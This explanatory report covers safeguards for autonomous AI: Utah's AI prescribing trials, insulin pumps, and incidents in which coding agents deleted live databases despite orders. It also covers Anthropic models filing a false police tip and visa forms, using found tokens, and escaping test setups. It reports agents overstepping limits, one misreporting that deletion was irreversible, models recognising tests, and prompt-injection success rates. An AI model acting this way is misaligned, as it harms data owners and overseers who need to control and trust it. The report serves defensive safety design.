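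The new task is harder than a renewal because no physician has already decided that the patient should take the drug. Utah compensated with narrower limits, which it describes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The system may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. It must turn away or hand over anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla Health can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stop" (a condition that should have blocked the prescription) across hundreds of cases. The last stage is a monthly check of at least 10% of cases.

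These terms improve on Doctronic's. They set a passing mark, whereas the Doctronic agreement lists measures such as the agreement rate without setting a required score. The choice of measure would matter, since Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test on the measure where it scored 91% but pass on the one where it scored 97%. In the acne trial, a severe adverse event or critical failure also immediately returns the system to full human review. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

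The rule about hard stops may be less strict than it sounds. If 300 patients go through the first stage and 5% of them should trigger a hard stop, that is only 15 patients. A system that catches all 15 could still plausibly miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run. Utah could estimate the miss rate much more reliably by testing the system on several hundred invented patients who should all be turned away.

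### Earned trust or low risk

A regulator can loosen a limit because the system has performed well so far, or because the patient is unlikely to come to much harm. Robot safety rules rely mainly on how much harm is likely, so a robot may not move faster beside a worker just because it has gone a year without accidents.

Utah uses risk to set a trial's drug lists and exclusions, and to decide which cases the system must pass to a physician. It uses the system's track record to decide how closely physicians check everything else. Once a group of drugs reaches phase two, physicians follow the same checking rule for a healthy 30-year-old and a frail 85-year-old who take the same pill.

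A good average can hide poor results for the patients who most need protection. If 5% of patients are frail, and the system makes a dangerous error in 2% of their renewals but almost never in anyone else's, then about 12 of 250 renewals would be for frail patients. There is a 78% chance that none of those 12 would involve a dangerous error. The system would then advance with no dangerous errors on record, and frail patients would lose their protection along with everyone else.

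The office states a better principle in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: "the evidence we require rises with the risk". Its threshold does not follow this principle, because every group of drugs needs the same 250 prescriptions. The $3/n$ rule offers a way to vary the number, although Utah does not use it this way. If an error does harm $h$, the expected harm per renewal after $n$ clean reviews could still be as high as $3h/n$. To keep that figure the same for every drug, $n$ has to rise in proportion to $h$. If a mistake with a blood thinner does ten times as much harm as one with an allergy tablet, and 250 reviews are enough for the tablet, the blood thinner needs 2,500.

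Reviewing that many renewals would take a long time for rarely used drugs and delay any benefit the system brings patients. It may make more sense to require a physician's approval for those drugs permanently. The extra conditions Utah proposed for blood thinners are already a step toward this.

### Automated insulin delivery

For a decade, medicine has used software that changes drug doses without human approval. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but an overdose can cause seizures or death within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. Most of these systems still require the user to enter meals. No physician could approve each adjustment, especially at night, so the safeguards have to be in the device.

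The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, an automated insulin pump, in September 2016 as the first system of its kind. Its algorithm could not deliver insulin above a maximum rate based on the patient's recent needs. If the sensor readings stopped or became unreliable, the pump switched to a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then returned to the settings that the patient and physician had programmed. It kept delivering insulin because a patient without it can also become dangerously ill.

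The FDA first approved the 670G for people aged 14 and over and extended this to children from seven in 2018. It warned against using the device in younger children or in anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day, because the system could not work safely with such small amounts. Approval thus depended on both the device's track record and the risk to patients, since the manufacturer had to produce evidence for each younger age group and could not rely on good results in adults.

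In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023, Wadwa and colleagues randomly assigned 102 such children, aged two to five, to a newer automated system, Control-IQ, or to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, the 68 children using Control-IQ spent 69.3% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 56.7% before the trial. The other 34 went from 54.9% to 55.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day.

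Two children in the automated group and one in the other had a severe episode of low blood sugar, or 2.9% of each group. One child in the automated group also developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. With so few events, the trial could not show whether the automated system makes such emergencies more or less common. But it measured the children's blood sugar directly and compared it with that of similar children on ordinary treatment, so its evidence of benefit is much stronger than a physician's agreement with the software. Utah would learn more about Doctronic's system from a trial of this design in older patients with several prescriptions than from another 250 approvals by the company's own physicians.

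## Incident reports from live computer systems

Utah's regulators decided in advance which drugs a medical AI system could renew and who would check its work. People who use coding agents usually have to set such limits themselves, most easily by typing them into the chat. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, typed his limits into the chat in July 2025, but the agent deleted his live database anyway.

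### Replit: a freeze that existed only in writing

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on a web app for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post. He then declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware quotes his order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs counts eleven orders not to touch the live system.

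The agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, probably on 17 July. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* gives the date as 18 July, but that is the date of a post in which Lemkin described the deletion as happening at the end of the previous day.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the live database, according to Dhaka Stream. This means the workspace where the agent was building the app was connected to the app's real data. Lemkin had already told the agent that a live system existed and was off limits, so a lack of information is an unlikely explanation, as it was for Mythos 5 in the UK institute's replay. The agent may still have confused the live system with its workspace.

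The people in the database probably noticed nothing, since the records were business contacts and Replit recovered them. The harm was mainly to Lemkin, who lost time and believed for a while that he had lost the data. This case would rank low under a limit based on possible injury, even though the same kind of command could delete a clinic's appointment records.

A freeze would have worked if Replit had enforced it by removing the agent's permission to change the database. Masad said the deletion "should never be possible", and Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit refunded Lemkin and promised to isolate the agent from live systems.

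### PocketOS: a test task with a key to the live system

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that some of these firms cannot open their shops without it, and that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April 2026, which was a Friday. Some accounts say 25 April, the day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made the incident public.

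Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.

To do this, it needed a token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so a single command deleted both, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

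The agent most likely took the volume to be part of the test environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS as running the agent against live infrastructure. These descriptions can both be true, because the task concerned the test copy but the agent could reach a token for the live system. The separation between the two systems was not enforced.

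The rental firms' disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The firms had to reconstruct missing recent bookings and customer records by hand. Neither they nor their customers had any warning, and the agent could see only a storage volume and a token.

Reports disagree about whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reports that the newest usable backup was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover the data created after it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the data was eventually recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion.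 Techzine may describe the situation before he stepped in. If Cooper could restore the deleted data, Railway must still have had a copy that Crane could not reach. A restore button like the one Masad described at Replit might have spared the rental firms much of the outage.

Techzine lists three weaknesses on the hosting side: commands that destroy data without further checks, tokens with overly broad permissions, and backups stored with the data they protect. It does not report that Railway has fixed any of them.

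### Which limits would have stopped the deletion

Under the speed rule, no pace is safe if a single action can exceed the harm limit. The PocketOS agent could delete the whole database with one command, so slowing it to one command an hour would not have kept it within that limit.

A slower pace would have left an hour between finding the token and using it. Someone reading the agent's log could have stepped in then, but only if they recognised the danger, which the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did.

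The table applies several limits to the reported sequence of events. Nobody has tested them on this case.

| Limit | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One command an hour | The same deletion, some hours later |
| A monitor that stops the agent after 35 seconds | The deletion is over 26 seconds before the stop |
| A token that works only for web domains | Railway rejects the command |
| A second credential, which the agent lacks, for deleting live storage | Railway rejects the command |
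| Nightly backups stored elsewhere | The deletion succeeds, but at most a day's data is lost |

The third and fourth limits work because they cap what a single action can do. A confirmation prompt would be weaker, since an agent that requests the deletion of a volume can also confirm it, unless confirming requires something the agent does not have.

Backups reduce the harm each action can do. If the rental firms took 200 bookings a day (an invented figure) and the newest backup was 90 days old, one deletion would lose 18,000 bookings. With nightly backups, it would lose at most 200. To limit the loss to 100, PocketOS would need a backup every 12 hours. The firms would still face an outage while someone restored the data, so backups do not replace a cap.

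Railway could also take a deleted volume offline immediately but keep its contents for a few days. The outage would alert the owner while the data still existed. Postponing the whole deletion might work less well, because the volume would keep working in the meantime and the owner could easily miss the pending deletion.

### False tips and visa forms

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and worked around access restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

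In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) prints the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The site contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

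Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it treated a working police form as part of an exercise. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but did not prohibit sending forms. An invented tip is not destructive in the technical sense, so the model could send one without clearly breaking a rule.

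Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police on the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" behind the page. A plausible tip could have taken up detectives' time and raised a family's hopes. This one was marked as spam and never reached investigators. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the site would catch a similar tip again.

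Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. To prevent the tip, the test needed either a block on sending data to outside sites or saved copies of the pages with no connection to the originals. Slowing the model down would not have prevented it, because the model had to send only one form. Faster detection would not have prevented it either, but would have shortened the time in which the same test could send others.

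Practice copies need to fail safely, however. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department site in May and August 2026 after practice versions failed to load. A factory robot should stop when its safety scanner breaks, but these agents moved to the live site when they lost the safe one. If they had had no network route to the real site, the task would have failed.

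Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", where Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. The PocketOS agent also met an obstacle, searched for a token and used it because it worked. A token does not show what its owner meant it for, so the system that accepts it has to restrict it to that use.

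### Written instructions and technical separation

Lemkin's agent did not follow clear instructions, and Haiku 4.5's instructions left a gap. Instructions can also contain false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models broke into real organisations' systems. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has good reason to treat every target as fictional.

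Anthropic thinks instructions that stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of the October failures, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But the company notes that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. Even an outright ban did not always stop Mythos 5 in the UK institute's replay.

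Under technical separation, an agent working on a test copy has no credentials for the live system and no network route to it. This would have protected Lemkin's database whether the agent misunderstood his orders or disregarded them. Unlike a list of prohibitions, technical separation does not require anyone to foresee every harmful action.

Separation can fail too, usually because someone set it up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had made use of various configuration errors in the company's closed test environments, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary in evaluations that used its own containment tools. An OpenAI agent did break out of its test environment and into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake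 murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

An operator should therefore check the separation before each run, for instance by trying to reach the live system with the agent's credentials and cancelling the run if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic has added a second barrier, a program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the October report. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of mistake.

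Some work eventually has to reach the live system. A hospital can let an agent find duplicate patient records in a copy. Staff can then run the merges they approve through a tool that accepts nothing else, so the agent never holds credentials for the live system. If an urgent fault appears only in the live system, the hospital may have to give the agent temporary access with tight limits on what it can change.

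### How much incident reports can prove

Companies that report incidents rarely say how many runs had none. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity incidents is an exception that gives the number of transcripts searched. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The company later found a fourth in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to about one in 120 million.

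The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The rate from the wider search looks reassuring partly because Anthropic counted many runs in which the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything. Neither figure applies to customers' agents, which do different work with different safeguards. There is no comparable count for Replit or PocketOS, and no comparison with how often human engineers delete live databases by mistake.

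Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had reason to stress the faults of Cursor and Railway rather than the token left in his own company's files. Masad was defending a product. Anthropic judged the impact of its own models' actions to be minimal without naming the organisations affected. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

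Secondhand accounts add further errors. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected by the October incidents, whereas Anthropic says only that it briefed the White House about them. The OECD's incident monitor summarises the PocketOS case in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated.

The agents' own explanations are even weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. It admitted acting without permission after Lemkin asked a leading question, "So you deleted our entire database without permission". The PocketOS agent wrote a similar confession, and The Verge warns readers to be sceptical of details that come from the chatbot. A language model can give a convincing account of its motives whether or not that account reflects what caused the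 action. Server logs are better evidence of which commands ran and when, but they cannot establish whether the agent knew that the system was live.

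## Surveys and usage records of people avoiding safety limits

The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database overstepped a limit he wanted to keep. People also remove limits themselves, often because the limits get in their way. Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, where accident insurers have twice asked safety experts how often workers disable the guards on factory machines.

### Defeated guards in German factories

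A typical machine guard is a hinged cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the cover. Defeating the guard means disabling it so that the machine runs anyway. A 2006 study by the predecessor of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, drew on 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies. Safety inspectors and companies' own safety specialists filled in about 65% of them. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated almost 37% of guards. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this figure into 14% defeated permanently and 23% defeated temporarily.

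These figures are estimates. The companies' specialists gave a lower one, just under a third. The specialists may know their machines better, or they may see fewer defeated guards because workers can usually restore the guards quickly before an inspection.

Of the reasons respondents gave for defeating guards, 43% concerned time, such as faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Inspectors also examined 202 cases in workshops. Defeating the guard took about 12 minutes on average, and the company tolerated it in almost 60% of cases. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. About 5% of operators did not know that their machine had a defeated guard.

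When workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated for automatic operation in 69% of cases. Impatience doesn't explain every case, since on roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a guard for automatic operation or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job otherwise.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier survey's 37% because it covers many industries, and the figure for wood and metalworking is 39.6%. The newer survey also counts machines instead of guards. The share of machines will usually be higher, because a machine counts as defeated if even one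 of its guards is. The two surveys therefore can't show whether metalworking has become safer.

About half the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a manager was aware of a defeated guard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents were also about twice as common, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%. Tolerance may well cause some of this difference, but respondents who know what their managers overlook may also hear about more accidents.

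Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers. DGUV says people find these devices less of a hindrance. This is encouraging for speed and separation monitoring, which relies on similar sensors.

### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

EN 1088, the European standard in force during the 2006 study, required guard switches that people could not defeat by hand or with a readily available object. ISO 14119, which replaced it in 2013, also requires designers to consider why people might want to defeat the switches.

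The designer lists the tasks in each operating mode, from normal production to clearing a jam, and checks whether an operator can do them with the guard working. The incentive to defeat the guard is high if a task is impossible that way, and there is still some incentive if the task is only slower or harder to see. The designer then tries to remove the incentive, for example by adding a mode that lets the machine move slowly with the cover open while the operator holds down a switch. If an incentive remains, the guard needs extra protection against tampering. DGUV offers an assessment matrix for the same purpose.

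Protective devices can fail completely when their design doesn't account for the work people need to do. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two reviews of machinery that protective devices had made unusable.

A hospital could use the same method for an AI agent. Suppose the agent may change current patients' records only after a supervisor approves, but no supervisor works at night. The agent could not correct an urgent error at 3 a.m. without breaking the limit, so the hospital should expect night staff to look for a way around it. ISO 14119 does not cover such agents, but asking its questions would reveal this problem before anyone was tempted to bypass the limit.

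### Children with adult accounts

Children often avoid online limits by giving a false age. *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024), a survey for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covered 1,709 social media users aged 8 to 17. It estimated that 22% of those with a profile had at least one that gave their age as 18 or over. Among children aged 8 to 12, the figure was 17%.

BBC's *'It's so easy to lie'* described the 22% as children who falsely claim to be 18 or over, but a smaller lie can have the same result. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to join will appear to be 18 at 15. As with the guards, the false age stays in place long after its purpose has gone.

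Ofcom relied on children's own answers and treats its figure as a minimum. An earlier pilot, reported in *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022), gave a higher share, but Ofcom later changed the calculation, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. Ofcom has cancelled the next survey because its method is no longer feasible under new child-protection rules (*Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*).

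Those rules took effect in July 2025 and led many services to introduce stronger age checks. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 that autumn. Of these children, 32% said they had bypassed an age check, including 13% who had entered a false birthdate. Among parents, 26% had allowed it or helped, and parents in the charity's focus groups said they did so only when they thought the activity was safe.

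A later Ofcom finding seems to contradict this. Only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. The surveys differ in their questions and age groups, and children may hesitate to tell a regulator's researchers that they broke a rule. The most important difference may be what counts as an "age check". AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*, which comes from the age-check industry, stresses that the most common way around the checks was to enter a false birthdate, and a form that accepts any date barely checks age.

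People can also avoid a limit by switching to a service that doesn't have it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks. Many sites that introduced checks lost a large share of their visitors, while some without checks gained popularity, which gives operators a reason not to introduce checks. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, similarly expects users to move to the least restricted chatbots. She notes that people can use Google's Gemini without an account, so protections tied to a teenager's account cannot reach everyone.

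### Approval prompts that users switch off

Many adult programmers also remove the limits on a tool they use for their own work. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code started with approval prompts off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

Many users had also written rules that approve commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allowed any command and another 43% whose rules did so in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

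These records show what people did, so they don't depend on honest answers, but they don't show how much danger resulted. Some of the sessions may have run in a closed environment where the agent couldn't damage anything of value, and the 62% includes people who switched the prompts off only once. Anthropic was also promoting its automated check, as it was in its experiment on approval.

### Why easy limits disappear

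| Limit | How often people avoid it | What the limit costs them | What avoiding it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards, Germany, 2020–2022 | 27% of machines | Time and a clear view of the work | About 12 minutes (2006 study) |
| Age limits on social media, UK, 2024 | 22% of children with a profile appear to be adults | Access to a service or feature | A false date of birth |
| Approval prompts, June 2026 | 25% of sessions start without them | Constant interruptions | A change of setting |

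The percentages measure different things, so they cannot rank the limits. But in each case a limit costs people time or access, and they can remove it with little effort. A simple inequality, which is not taken from the surveys, shows when this pays:

$$s \times n > e + c$$

Here $s$ is the time a person saves on each use, $n$ is the number of uses before somebody restores the limit, $e$ is the effort of removing the limit, and $c$ is the person's expected loss from an accident or a reprimand, measured in time.

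Suppose a guard delays an operator by one minute each time it is opened, and the operator has to open it 20 times a shift. If $c$ is close to zero, an operator who spends 12 minutes defeating the guard recovers that time after 12 uses, before the first shift is over. Over 220 shifts, the operator saves about 73 hours. Answering a prompt takes only seconds, but so does switching it off, and Anthropic says that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to prompts.

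The inequality includes harm to other people only if the person who removes the limit also bears it. Machine operators bypass safety guards even though they risk their own hands, partly because they underestimate the danger. A technician who switches off an agent's prompts may put only strangers at risk, and so has even less reason to leave the prompts on.

### Users, operators, attackers and AI systems

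Stricter limits for vulnerable people give them a reason to hide their vulnerability, which would leave them without the protection. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers gives them a reason to hide their age. Adults can also have a reason to hide a mental health condition. In Yildirim's experiment, agents did worse on harmless tasks when users disclosed one, and a user who noticed this might stop mentioning it.

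Operators have a similar incentive to label a live system as a test if that lets an agent work faster. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but there is a parallel in factories. In the newer German survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat guards, most often during installation and test runs. DGUV warns that employees may take this as encouragement to do the same later. A test label can also become wrong without anyone lying, if a trial version gradually gains real users and nobody updates its settings.

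Attackers benefit when other people remove safety limits. They can plant instructions in a web page or file so that an agent that reads them acts against its user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 such scenarios, ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03% of attempts with full access, and in 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. A user who switches off such a reviewer to save time could make an attack more than three times as likely to succeed.

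None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with Anthropic's automated check. Without the check, 0.09% succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models. Anthropic paid for the comparison, which left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

The AI system is the fourth party that may avoid a limit. Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test but not in live use.

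### Remedies and their costs

Removing needless restrictions reduces the incentive to evade the rest. Anthropic's automated check, for example, interrupts the user only when it finds a problem it can't resolve. The software company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. The automated check misses some dangerous commands, though, and fewer prompts give people fewer chances to catch them.

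A better default may also fail to reach the people who most need it. Anthropic keeps any default that users have already chosen. It may ask them once whether they want to switch, but someone who has already turned approvals off can decline. The automated check mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, but those rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

Removing restrictions does little to stop attackers, because they want the harmful action itself. The limit has to be hard to remove to stop them, or to stop an AI system that works around obstacles.

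One way to achieve this is to let someone who gains nothing from loosening a limit decide when to loosen it. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set the default for all employees. But authority alone is not enough, since factory managers who want higher output often tolerate bypassed machine guards, and some parents help their children get past age checks. In a hospital, a patient-safety officer would be a better choice than a manager whose budget benefits when the agent works faster.

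However, an outsider may not understand the work and may impose the kind of limit that people evade. Requesting exceptions also takes time, and the delay can harm a patient. The hospital could let staff on duty loosen the limit in an emergency if the system records who did it and restores the limit after an hour. Automatic expiry would keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent, which happened with most of the guards. But if an hour is too short for the work, staff will keep renewing the exception without thinking about it.

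Another option is to give everyone the stricter version, so that no one gains by lying about their age. Koh quotes a proposal by Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University to make youth safety filters the default for all chatbot users. This would protect vulnerable adults too, but other adults would lose access to material they have every right to see. If adults could switch the filters off by declaring their age, teenagers would again have a reason to lie.

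Audits can find settings with false labels by comparing each label with what the system does. For instance, an auditor can check whether a supposed test database holds real names or receives new bookings every day. If 5% of a large company's labels are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 1% are wrong, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. A hospital with 40 systems should check them all.

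The auditor has to choose the sample and the date, because the team that runs the systems could otherwise correct its labels just before the audit. Audits take staff time and may expose private records to another person. Automatic checks reduce both problems. In the newer German survey, the most popular remedy was "intelligent safeguards", chosen by 72.4% of respondents. These include control systems that detect when someone has defeated a guard. A hospital's software could similarly alert the safety officer whenever a system labelled as a test connects to live patient records, and block the agent until someone corrects the label.
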